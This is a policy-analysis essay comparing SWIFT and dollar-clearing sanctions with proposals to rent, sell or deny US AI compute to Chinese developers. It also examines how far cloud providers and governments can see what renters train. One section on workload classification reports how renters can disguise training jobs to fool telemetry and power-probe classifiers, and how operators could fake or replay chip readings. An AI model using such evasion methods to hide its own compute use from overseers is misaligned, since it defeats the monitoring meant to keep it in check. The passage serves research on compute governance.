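An EU official predicted that cutting Iranian banks off from SWIFT could "seriously cripple" Iranian banking. Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, but the cutoff was not the only cause. A US law of December 2011 threatened foreign banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank, and the EU stopped buying Iranian oil altogether in July 2012. Losing some of its biggest customers would have reduced Iran's exports even if its banks had kept their access to SWIFT.

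The negotiations over Iran's nuclear program are the clearest sign that the cutoff mattered. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, made ending the SWIFT ban a top priority, and its removal became a key part of the July 2015 agreement. In return for relief from this and other sanctions, Iran agreed to give up most of its enriched uranium and to limit further enrichment for years. This is the largest concession in any of the cases here, but Iran made it to a broad coalition that included China and Russia, after several kinds of sanctions had hurt it at the same time.

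### BNP Paribas and the fear of losing dollars

SWIFT reconnected Iranian banks in 2016, so they could send payment messages again, but Washington still prohibited American banks from clearing dollars for Iran. This allows a rough separation of the two systems' effects. Most large European banks stayed away, and in April 2016 the governor of Iran's central bank, Valiollah Seif, complained that the country had gained almost nothing from the nuclear deal. Banks had other reasons for caution, such as Iran's weak controls on money laundering, but access to SWIFT was not enough to bring them back.

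In June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty to breaking US sanctions and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. US prosecutors said that between 2004 and 2012 the bank had moved more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The bank and many of its staff were French, but the payments were in dollars and passed through New York, which put them under US law. New York's financial regulator also made the bank stop dollar clearing for a year, starting in January 2015, in the business lines behind the worst violations, such as oil and gas finance.

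The penalty fell on a company and required nothing of France, but it changed how banks elsewhere behaved, because a global bank can survive a large fine more easily than the loss of its dollar business. The United States can therefore get foreign banks to enforce its sanctions without having authority over them in their home countries.

The case also shows that a payment message with the right account numbers can still hide who is behind the payment. BNP Paribas employees had left sanctioned clients' names out of payment messages and routed money through other banks to hide its origin. US authorities took years to uncover the practice.

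Strict enforcement can hurt people who have broken no rules. Correspondent banks can be liable for violations by the banks they serve, and checking a small bank in a risky country may cost more than its business is worth. The number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about 22 percent between 2011 and 2019, and the decline was especially steep in Latin America. Cipriani and colleagues attribute the decline to high costs and low profits.

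### Iran again, 2018

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement. The EU stayed in, so European law gave SWIFT no reason to disconnect Iranian banks. The US Treasury told SWIFT to disconnect the Iranian banks covered by renewed US sanctions within six months or face sanctions itself. SWIFT complied that November, saying it was protecting the stability of the global financial system.

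This weakens the claim that the United States and Europe have to agree before anyone can use SWIFT to exclude others. Washington had no direct authority over SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, but SWIFT's member banks depend on the dollar, so the threat was enough. Control over dollar clearing therefore gave the United States a way to control SWIFT's messages too.

Washington got the exclusion it wanted, but Iran did not accept a stricter nuclear agreement, and in 2019 it began to exceed the limits in the old one. The same measure had contributed to the 2015 deal. One likely reason it failed to produce another after 2018 is that Iran had already seen the United States take back the relief it had promised. European governments also opposed the second cutoff, and some began to discuss payment channels of their own.

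### Russia, 2022

On February 26, 2022, two days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU, the United States and several allies announced that they would remove some Russian banks from SWIFT. The EU again issued the regulations. SWIFT disconnected seven Russian and three Belarusian banks, along with their subsidiaries, on March 12, and three more Russian banks and one more Belarusian bank in June.

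The cutoff was deliberately partial. European countries still bought Russian gas and needed a way to pay for it, so the first round spared Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, which handled many of the energy payments. The states with authority over the hub were unwilling to accept the consequences of a full cutoff.

The United States ordered American banks to close Sberbank's correspondent accounts by late March 2022, but the EU did not remove Sberbank from SWIFT until June. In between, Sberbank could send SWIFT messages but could not settle dollars through American banks, which was much the same position Iran's banks were in in 2016.

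The Russian economy shrank by 1 to 2 percent in 2022, much less than the 8.5 percent the International Monetary Fund had forecast that April. The SWIFT cutoff's effect is hard to isolate because Western governments had also frozen roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and restricted technology exports, while high energy prices supported the economy. Cipriani and colleagues call restrictions on the payment system particularly disruptive, but they do not estimate what the SWIFT cutoff alone cost Russia or Iran.

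The SWIFT ban on Russian banks did not get Russia to withdraw from Ukraine, but it kept some value in negotiations. In March 2025 the Kremlin made reconnecting Rosselkhozbank, the state agricultural bank, a condition for a truce in the Black Sea.

### How far the comparison with compute goes

Among these cases, BNP Paribas is the closest parallel to a data center operator in Malaysia or Indonesia. The United States had little authority over the bank in France, but it could threaten the bank's access to dollar clearing, which the bank could not get elsewhere. It could likewise threaten a foreign operator's supply of Nvidia chips.

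Monitoring carries over to compute less well than blocking does. Treasury analysts start with a suspect and look for that person's payments, which SWIFT's standard message format makes easy. A government monitoring compute may already know that the customer is ByteDance but want to know what ByteDance is building, and no standard form has a field for that. A payment with the wrong details can also go astray, whereas a training job runs just as well if the contract describes it as something else.

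Losing remote compute also takes less away from an AI developer than losing SWIFT or dollar clearing takes from a bank. A bank needs the network for each new payment, so exclusion disrupts its business from the first day. A company that loses compute after it has finished training a model still has the weights. Inference is more like banking, because every request needs chips.

| | International payments | Rented compute |
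|---|---|---|
| What the customer has left after a cutoff | Its money, unless a bank freezes it, but no normal way to make the next payment | Any model it has trained and copied, but no chips from that provider for further training or inference |
| What a record looks like | A message with standard fields for names, accounts and amounts | Whatever code and data the renter uploads, plus the provider's account and billing records |
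| Reason to tell the truth | Money may not arrive if the account details are wrong, though the sender can hide who is behind it | None in the job itself, which runs the same under a false description |
| Who keeps the records | SWIFT for most messages between banks, as well as the banks themselves | Each provider separately |
| Source of American authority | Dollar accounts at US banks, and SWIFT's data center in Virginia | US law over American providers, and export rules for chips |
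| Who can stop the customer at once | The correspondent bank or SWIFT | The operator of the data center |
| Alternatives for the customer | Other currencies and slower ways to send messages | Other providers with similar chips, or chips of its own |
| What allies get from cooperating | Leads about terrorists in their own countries | No established equivalent, while operators risk losing Chinese customers |

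## The proposal to rent compute to rivals, and the alternatives

Some researchers want Washington to deliberately preserve foreign dependence on American compute, similar to the dependence on SWIFT that banks had already developed when Washington discovered how it could use that network. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, made this case to BIS, which had asked for public comments on rented chips. Lennart Heim was then a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Janet Egan was a master's student at Harvard on leave from the Australian government. They advised against a general ban and recommended that American companies keep renting chips to Chinese customers, track the largest ones, and refuse only customers the government had specific reasons to fear.

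### Control over a chip and control over its use

Heim and Egan start from a weakness of export controls. The government can influence where a chip goes first, but after that the buyer can resell it or combine it with thousands of others for a military project. A company that rents out compute supplies it from one moment to the next and can stop at any time. Their comparison covers four kinds of control:

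| What the government wants to control | Exported chips | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries have access | The first destination only, with no direct control over resale | Yes, if providers check their customers well enough |
| Who the user is | Only at the first sale | Possible, with continuing identity checks |
| What the user does | Nothing, once the chip is sold | Possible in part, because the amount of compute a customer uses indicates the size of the project |
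| Changes to the terms later | None | The provider can restrict or stop use at any time |

They add that the government can still punish illegal resale it discovers, and that future chips might have built-in limits on who can use them.

The comparison applies best to American providers. When a foreign company such as Indosat owns the chips, the US government has little more control than the middle column describes.

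### The 2023 scheme

Heim and Egan proposed know-your-customer checks for anyone who uses more than a set amount of compute. They took their threshold, 10^26 operations to train one model, from an executive order that President Biden had issued that October and President Trump later revoked. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and they assumed that a training job achieves 40 percent of that. At that rate, a job at the threshold would need about 70 million chip-hours. To finish in 60 days, a developer would have to rent about 48,000 H100s, which would cost around $350 million at $5 per chip-hour.

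Few customers buy compute on that scale, so the checks would burden few companies. But the checks would also miss some rentals that have since caused alarm. At the same rate, INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta would take about 16 months to reach the threshold, while the 36,000-chip cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would take about a month. Heim and Egan also wanted the government to watch smaller users, though less closely. Providers would report every six months how much compute they had rented to each region, and would share information about customers who came close to the threshold, in case they were splitting a large job between several providers.

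Above the threshold, providers would have to refuse companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. Other Chinese companies could keep renting until a new generation of models proved dangerous, and then the government could extend the ban. Heim and Egan expected Washington to learn of such dangers early, because American developers would probably build those models first and had to report their safety tests to the government.

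They thought a general ban would cost American providers business and send customers to countries with looser rules. It would also encourage China to develop its own supply, and the United States would lose intelligence and leverage.

### "Rent, not sell"

The slogan "rent, not sell" dates from August 2025, days after President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argued that the United States should offer Chinese customers cloud access instead of selling them chips. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) credits the idea to Egan and Heim and describes it as renting out chips located in the United States or closely allied countries. Many of the Southeast Asian rentals therefore do not fit that description.

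The commentary claims that renting would bring in more money than selling, because Nvidia would still sell the chips and an American cloud company would then earn rent on them. Customers could be screened for links to the Chinese military. Renting would also give Washington lasting leverage, since "every renewal becomes a negotiation opportunity", whereas a buyer replaces its chips only every three or four years.

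The point about renewals depends on short contracts. Under the five-to-seven-year contracts that Tan describes in Southeast Asia, a Chinese customer would renew less often than an owner would buy new chips. A provider could still cut the customer off mid-contract, but that would be much more hostile than bargaining hard over a renewal.

In 2023, Heim and Egan argued against a ban on rentals, whereas the 2025 RAND commentary argued mainly against chip sales. Renting is better than selling if it earns similar revenue and leaves the United States with more control. It is better than a ban only if its benefits also outweigh the help it gives Chinese developers.

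### The argument in five premises

The full case for renting, as opposed to refusing, can be set out like this:

1. Rivals will want to rent the compute.
2. The host state can see how they use it.
3. The host state can limit or end their access whenever it chooses.
4. What rivals gain from the compute in the meantime is worth less than the information and leverage the host state gains.
5. Renting does not speed up rivals' efforts to become independent more than refusal would.

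Therefore, the host state should rent compute to its rivals.

Heim and Egan defend the premises about visibility and control in the most detail. A provider knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because it has to bill for them. But they concede that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. They also advise against making providers inspect code or data, since customers would object and might leave. A government that followed this advice could learn that ByteDance had used 50,000 chips for two months and could infer that a large model was on the way, but it would learn much less about what the model was for.

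Someone also has to collect the information. American cloud providers still have no binding duty to do so, as a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out in *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud, and this became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Heim and Egan proposed reporting rules to fill this gap, so their second premise describes what the government could see under such rules.

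They support the third premise by noting that a provider is technically able to cut off a customer's access, but they assume that the government would be willing to order this and that a rival would concede something to avoid it. The 2023 comment lists leverage as a benefit but does not suggest what Washington might use it to obtain.

Heim and Egan support the first premise by arguing that data centers cost so much to build that AI developers tend to rent. Chinese companies have since rented compute on a large scale, which supports this argument. However, most of the known deals are in third countries. If the customers went there partly to avoid American surveillance, as Tan suspects, they may not want to rent on the terms Heim and Egan propose.

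The fourth premise has the weakest support. Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that existing models had not shown serious national security risks, and that the government could tighten the rules once some did. They were judging models of GPT-4's generation, and their argument depends on the United States staying ahead and reacting in time. It also leaves out the ordinary commercial and scientific benefits to Chinese developers, which would matter to anyone who wants to preserve the American lead.

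On the fifth, they say that a ban would probably encourage China to build its own supply, but they offer no evidence. Heim sounded more resigned on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* in August 2025. He said that big Chinese technology companies were buying Huawei's chips alongside Nvidia's because they didn't know when Washington would cut them off, and that there was "no going back". He was talking about chip sales, but the same reasoning probably applies to rentals. If China will pursue independence whatever Washington does, then neither renting nor refusing to rent does extra harm, which removes one of the main objections to a ban.

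### Refusing both chips and rentals

Supporters of a ban think it makes no sense to block the sale of a chip and then let the same customer use it over the internet. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsors the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access as it controls exports. Export Compliance Daily's *House Passes Bill to End Export Control 'Loophole' for Chips* (2024) quotes Lawler as saying that China should have "absolutely no way" to get American technology for harmful purposes. When the House passed a new version in January 2026, he argued that export controls are only as strong as their weakest link, according to the Office of Rep. Michael Lawler's *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026). The bill has sponsors from both parties. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's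 endorsement, lists Democrats Rep. Jasmine Crockett and Sen. Ron Wyden among the bill's leaders.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party makes the fullest case for denying China cloud access. In a 2026 report, it argues that compute is what China lacks most. China has excellent engineers, but it can't make leading AI chips in large numbers. American officials estimated that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. AI Frontiers gives a much higher figure, 805,000, but says even that falls far short of Chinese demand. The committee concludes that China could not have a competitive AI industry without foreign chipmaking machines, memory and cloud access, along with capabilities copied from American models. It recommends that Congress prohibit Chinese entities from using the controlled chips through the cloud.

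Heim and Egan think the United States can use China's need for American compute as leverage, provided that it keeps supplying some. The committee thinks the United States should supply none, because every rented chip helps China meet that need. The committee thus rejects the fourth premise, that what China gains is worth less than what the United States gets in return.

The committee isn't much worried about driving China toward independence either, since Beijing set that goal in 2015 and has repeated it since. Its report quotes Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said of Nvidia's H200 that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". The committee also points out that the factories that package AI chips and the companies that make their memory can't keep up with demand, so chips for China use up parts that American companies need. It makes this argument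 about sales, but the argument also applies to renting, because a chip in Johor that ByteDance uses is just as unavailable to an American developer.

Tan also reports the opposite argument, that renting compute to Chinese companies weakens American leverage. If Chinese companies can rent the best chips, they have less reason to care whether Washington lets them buy slightly worse ones. Closing off rentals would make export licenses more valuable in negotiations. The United States has already bargained with such licenses, for instance to help secure Chinese rare earth minerals.

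John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, suggested a middle course in an August 2025 letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). American companies could sell China chips slightly better than the best it makes in quantity, as long as China's total computing power stayed under a limit. The Remote Access Security Act would authorize controls where remote use of an item could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Act would not itself ban anything.

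Those who would refuse to rent compute to rivals also want more monitoring. Moolenaar and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 to stop China from, in Gottheimer's words, "simply renting what they can't buy". The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The CNAS fellow also favors customer checks so that providers know whom to turn away, whereas Heim and Egan wanted much the same checks so that most customers could keep their access.

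### Selling chips to keep buyers attached

Those who favor chip sales want Chinese developers to get used to American technology. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, its programming software, and a developer who has built everything on CUDA would find it hard to switch. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, recounted on ChinaTalk's podcast that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of getting China "addicted" to American AI technology. Each sale by Nvidia also deprives Huawei of a customer, and of money and experience that would help it improve.

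Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) extends the argument to markets outside China. A shortage of American chips would give Huawei a bigger market at home and lead it to invest more. Huawei already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and AI systems increasingly run partly on such devices and partly in data centers. If Huawei's AI chips came close to Nvidia's, many of those customers would have a reason to buy everything from Huawei. Brookings therefore recommends selling China highly capable chips, though not the best ones.

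The Trump administration has used similar arguments. AI Frontiers reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, equated winning the AI race with market share. When Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, the administration said the sales would increase American chipmakers' market share while preserving the US lead in hardware, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026).

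Supporters of sales disagree with the rental proposal about independence, the subject of the fifth premise. The RAND commentary says that renting would bring benefits similar to those of selling. But if Chinese companies can use Nvidia chips only abroad, data centers inside China still need a supplier, and Huawei gets that business. Supporters of sales can therefore argue that renting encourages independence much as refusal does. This argument is weaker if Beijing won't let its companies buy the chips, and a later Brookings commentary reports that after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy it.

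Nvidia's own position is less clear. Tan reports its view that broad access to American compute ties foreign developers to American technology, which seems to apply to rentals too. But in November 2026 the company told cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. The report came out nine days before the US government announced its new rule on remote access, so Nvidia may have been responding to political pressure more than changing its mind.

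Some people also favor selling chips to China because they think it makes war less likely. On the ChinaTalk podcast, the host, Jordan Schneider, discussed the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that China is less likely to attack Taiwan if it relies on chips made there. Heim accepted this only "on the margin", and Schneider doubted that AI chips would matter much in a decision about war. The chips that Chinese companies rent come from the same Taiwanese factories, so this argument is no reason to prefer selling to renting.

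### Leaving rentals open and holding restriction in reserve

The United States could also leave rentals unrestricted for now and save the restriction until it matters more. Tan infers from BIS's inaction under Biden and Trump that it held back for this reason. If China's AI development became more threatening, Washington could quickly cut off a large amount of compute. Until then, American companies would keep the business, and intelligence agencies could use their existing powers over American cloud providers to learn about Chinese developers. Tan considers the value of that intelligence an open question.

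This position overlaps with Heim and Egan's but needs no new system of customer checks. Heim and Egan imagine that the government can tighten or loosen access repeatedly as conditions change, but in the reasoning Tan describes, the United States "can pull this lever only once", because a cutoff would push China to speed up its own chip production. Those who accept this reasoning reject the third premise, that the host state can limit access whenever it chooses, or at least doubt that it can do so more than once without unacceptable consequences.

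Export controls can also provoke retaliation. In 2025 the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries majority-owned by restricted Chinese companies, and China responded with sweeping limits on rare earth exports. American tariffs had also contributed to the dispute. The two governments suspended the measures for a year, but China still makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the American defense industry needs.

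Third countries could also react badly. Customer checks would raise their data centers' expenses and drive away Chinese customers, and some operators might switch to Chinese chips to avoid American rules. Tan considers the danger of switching limited for now, because Chinese chipmakers have few AI chips to export. But the market in Southeast Asia is growing quickly, and countries that gave up American chips might also give up American technical standards. Tan presents these arguments without fully endorsing them, and expects the United States will eventually have to restrict cloud access if it keeps trying to hold back Chinese AI.

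The Trump administration used part of this reserve on November 16, 2026, when it announced its rule on remote access. The rule also requires overseas data centers that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Moolenaar welcomed the rule as a form of refusal and said the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). But under a license requirement, officials could in principle still approve some rentals and demand customer checks in return, which would come close to what Heim and Egan proposed in 2023.

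## What a cloud provider and its government can see

Heim and Egan's case for renting compute to rivals assumes that the host state can see what the rivals do with it. That assumption covers four separate questions: who the customer is, how much compute it uses, what kind of job it runs, and what the resulting model can do. A provider can tell from its billing records how much compute a customer uses, but it knows almost nothing about what the model can do unless it opens the customer's files.

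For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. Heim and Egan are among the paper's eight authors, so the main evidence on visibility comes partly from the people whose proposal depends on it. The table draws on that paper and on Heim and Egan's 2023 comment.

| Question | What the provider knows from billing and routine operation | What it could learn with more intrusion | What may stay hidden |
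|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Name, address, payment details, devices, and times and places of access | Who owns the company and who runs it | Anyone for whom the customer secretly acts |
| How much compute does it use? | The number and type of chips, and the hours of use | How hard each chip worked | What the same customer rents elsewhere |
| What kind of job does it run? | The layout of the cluster, its power use and its network traffic | Whether the chips are training a model, from detailed readings or the code itself | The purpose of the job |
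| What can the model do? | Only a rough guess from the size of the job | Its abilities in tests, if someone copies the model and runs it | What the developer later adds on other chips |

### Who the customer is and how much it uses

Customers can fake much of the information in their accounts, including names and internet addresses. This is harder for customers who want thousands of chips. Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that a customer usually had to negotiate to get more than 512 chips. Banks investigate their riskiest clients more closely, sometimes by commissioning intelligence reports on a company's ultimate owners. Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers could do the same for their few largest customers.

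A provider may know much more than the public does. Datasection evidently knows which company is behind its Tokyo intermediary, because it describes the company but refuses to name it. But a renter can also hide its owners from the provider.

The quantity of compute is much harder to fake, because the provider assigns the chips and has to bill for them. Customers don't usually share an AI chip, so the provider can attribute each chip's use to one customer. Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many operations a customer has run. The simple method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the time, and an assumed utilization, meaning the share of top speed that a real job achieves. For a better estimate, the provider can replace the assumed utilization with measurements, such as counts of the instructions each chip has executed.

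INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta has about 2,300 Blackwell chips. Suppose each performs 2.25×10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the job achieves 40 percent utilization, and it runs for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

2,300 × 2.25×10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6×10^25 operations

The assumed chip speed may be slightly low. ChinaTalk counts one B200 as 2.5 H100s. If an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, a B200 would perform 2.5×10^15, and the total would be 1.8×10^25 operations. The number format makes a bigger difference. Chips run roughly twice as fast on eight-bit numbers, so a job that used them could reach about 3.2×10^25 operations for the same bill.

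The job would use 1.6×10^25 operations, about a sixth of Heim and Egan's 2023 reporting threshold of 10^26. A job of this size is not trivial, since they noted that GPT-4, then one of the strongest models in the world, was also estimated to be well below the threshold. Tan writes that INF Tech's chips could adapt a frontier model but are "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. That seems too strong for a model at the 2023 threshold, which would need only about eight times as many chips for 60 days.

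The calculation also gives only an upper limit for any single job, because INF Tech could have trained several small models, served users, or left the chips idle for weeks. Still, the company could not have trained a model at the threshold on these chips in 90 days with eight-bit or 16-bit numbers. Even if every chip had run at full eight-bit speed the whole time, the total would have been about 8×10^25 operations.

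### What kind of job it runs

Large-scale training and inference look different from outside. Heim and Egan list several signs that a provider could check without reading a customer's code:

- The customer has to order the large, tightly connected cluster that training needs. A company can spread inference over smaller groups of chips in different places.
- A training cluster sends little data out of the building. An inference cluster constantly sends answers to many different internet addresses.
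- Chips in training exchange data heavily and follow a similar pattern across the cluster. Inference often slows down at night, when fewer people use the model.

A provider could also use software to classify computing jobs by type. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which such a classifier told ten AI model designs apart with 95 percent accuracy. They doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data center, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware. Even a 5 percent error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

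*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) improved on these results. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. None of them includes the customer's code or data. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, the classifier told training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, catching 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagging about 3 percent of other jobs.

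A 3 percent false-alarm rate matters when training is rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 rented machines, of which 50 are training a model. At these rates, the classifier would catch 49 of the 50 but would flag 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. A provider could lower that share by checking only its largest clusters and watching them for weeks.

Renters may also disguise training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier on 20 families of disguise, each time leaving the tested family out of its training data. Average accuracy was 92.2 percent, but it ranged from 43 to 87 percent on the hardest disguises. They tested machines with at most eight chips, so the results don't show how accurate the classifier would be on a cluster of thousands.

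Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded five seconds at a time while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. From the power draw alone, their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They also tested the software on four disguises for training that were new to it. It detected at least 99 percent of training under three of them but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, until they added a rule for that case that raised the rate to at least 98 percent.

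The disguises in that experiment slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a renter who used them would pay for about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. That is a serious cost for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a cluster, but a government-backed project might accept it.

Better classifiers may not help if training and inference jobs become more alike. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that developers increasingly improve results by using more compute at inference and by adapting models after the main training run. A provider could then classify every job correctly and still miss an important advance made in a job that looked like ordinary use.

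### Clusters that customers run themselves

These accuracy figures depend on readings that the provider can trust. When a customer rents a virtual machine, the customer controls only the programs running on top of the provider's software, which can read the chip directly. If the customer rents whole machines and installs its own operating system, the provider may lose those readings. The provider still knows which machines it rented out, how much electricity they draw and how much data moves between them. Heim and colleagues think that is enough to roughly estimate the compute used. A landlord such as DayOne probably sees even less.

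The problem is worse when a government distrusts the data center's operator. The operator controls the software that collects the readings, so it can invent them or replay old ones from an innocent job. Saleh K. (2026) writes in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current chips offer little trustworthy information about their own use. The paper experiments with timing and memory measurements for cases where neither the chip nor its operator is trustworthy. An external power probe also avoids the operator's software, but Gargiulo and Kulp say it needs physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site.

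Oracle could use such methods to monitor ByteDance, but the United States could not easily use them to monitor Indosat. American inspectors would have to work inside a data center in Jakarta, presumably with the consent of Indosat and the Indonesian government.

### Encrypted processing and what the model can do

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and crossing a network, but a chip normally has to decrypt data before it can work on it. "Confidential computing" also protects data while the chip is working on it, by keeping it in an area that the machine's owner can't read. Nvidia's H100 and some Intel and AMD server processors have this feature.

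A provider that offers confidential computing still knows the number of chips, the hours, the power use and the traffic, but it can't inspect the code, the training data or the finished model. The same technology could let a customer prove one fact, such as which data it used, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has yet fully validated such proofs in commercial use. The proofs also require a willing customer, so they are more useful for regulating a cooperative developer than for spying on a rival.

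Even when customers' data is unencrypted, providers rarely look at it. Their contracts generally promise not to open it without permission unless they must to keep the service running or comply with the law. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider can't currently check a model's design, training data or test results without direct access to the customer's code or data.

The biggest remaining gap is what the model can do. The amount of compute suggests how ambitious a project is, but two developers using the same amount can end up with very different models because their data and methods differ. A copy of the weights would help much more, although someone would still have to test the model for the abilities that worry the government. If the developer publishes its weights, as many Chinese companies do, American agencies can run those tests without a cloud provider's help.

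### How the information could reach the government

A provider does not normally pass on what it knows, since it has no general duty to do so. A 2024 proposal for customer identification would have covered only part of this information. Providers may also prefer not to look closely at a valuable customer. Heim and colleagues worry about false reporting when a provider and an AI developer depend heavily on each other, as Aolani and ByteDance might.

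The government can demand data in a criminal investigation. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 so that investigators could obtain data that an American provider stores abroad. But they must suspect a crime, and before November 2026 the rentals themselves were generally legal.

For intelligence, the main law is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). To get an order against a single target under Title I, the government must show a special court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. It could probably show this more easily for a Chinese state laboratory than for a private company such as INF Tech.

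Section 702 of the same act made collection much easier. It let agencies target foreigners outside the United States without a separate court order for each one, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote general procedures, which the court approved for up to a year, and the government could then direct providers to hand over data. The agencies identified targets by details such as email addresses and had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Heim and colleagues illustrate the reach of FISA demands with figures for Microsoft, which the government ordered to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts in 2022.

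Section 702's coverage of companies that only rent out compute is less clear. The law applied to an "electronic communication service provider", and in 2022 the court ruled that one unnamed company did not qualify. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, notes that the New York Times identified the company as a data center for cloud computing. According to NCJA's *privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill*, the court reportedly reasoned that a data center service does not itself let its users send or receive messages. A higher court agreed in 2023 and pointed out that Congress could update the law, according to a case summary by Haska (2024).

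Congress widened the definition in April 2024. The Senate Intelligence Committee said it intended the change only for the kind of company in that case, and that the government planned to use it on an "extremely small" number of such companies (Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024)). But the Brennan Center considers the wording extremely broad. Amazon and Google sell email and messaging as well as compute, so the older definition may already have covered them. A small company that only rents out AI chips looks more like the one that won in court.

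The committee's statement also says that agencies may not use Section 702 to target any entity inside the United States. A Chinese developer that rents through an American subsidiary might therefore be harder to target than one whose engineers log in from Shanghai.

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, along with the rest of its title, which contained the wider definition. Collection continues because the court approved another year of surveillance in March, and existing directives bind providers until that approval ends. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as March 17, 2027. If Congress has not renewed the law by then, agencies will generally need an individual order for each target.

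As of November 18, lawmakers had not settled whether to renew Section 702 through the annual defense bill. Much of the dispute is over whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. The proposed warrant requirement would do little to protect a Chinese company, because it covers only Americans. The monitoring of rivals depends more on whether Congress renews the law and how the law defines a provider.

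### Why the location matters

US surveillance law helps the US government monitor a third-country data center mainly if the operator is American. The government can make legal demands for information from Oracle about chips in Johor, though these may conflict with Malaysian law. It has much less authority over Indosat in Jakarta. The January 2026 rule requires lists of remote users, but these don't show what the users are training.

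The special advantage of renting out chips is that a company under American authority already has the data and must answer a lawful demand. American agencies can also break into foreign computer networks, but that is a weaker argument for renting because they could try it against a data center in Shanghai too.

Tan infers that Chinese companies rent compute in third countries to avoid American surveillance. This is plausible, but Tan cites no statement or document from a Chinese company that confirms it. Data center capacity is growing quickly in Southeast Asia, so the companies could have gone there for price and availability.

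ByteDance's behavior doesn't fit the inference well. It has rented from Oracle both in Johor and in the United States. A company that wanted above all to avoid American surveillance would have chosen a non-American operator in both places. ByteDance may still keep its most sensitive work elsewhere, or it may care more about getting enough chips.

### How much the intelligence is worth

Supporters of rentals can cite Heim and Egan's argument that if a Chinese company ordered a record amount of compute, BIS would know and could intervene. Totals for each country might also reveal a sudden rise in smaller jobs. This kind of warning requires only customer names and chip-hours, which providers already have, so no one has to read any code.

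There is very little public evidence that rentals have produced valuable intelligence. Tan says only that agencies "might be able to" learn about Chinese developers this way. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports the government's claim that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That figure covers every subject from terrorism to foreign governments, so it doesn't show that agencies learned anything from an AI training cluster.

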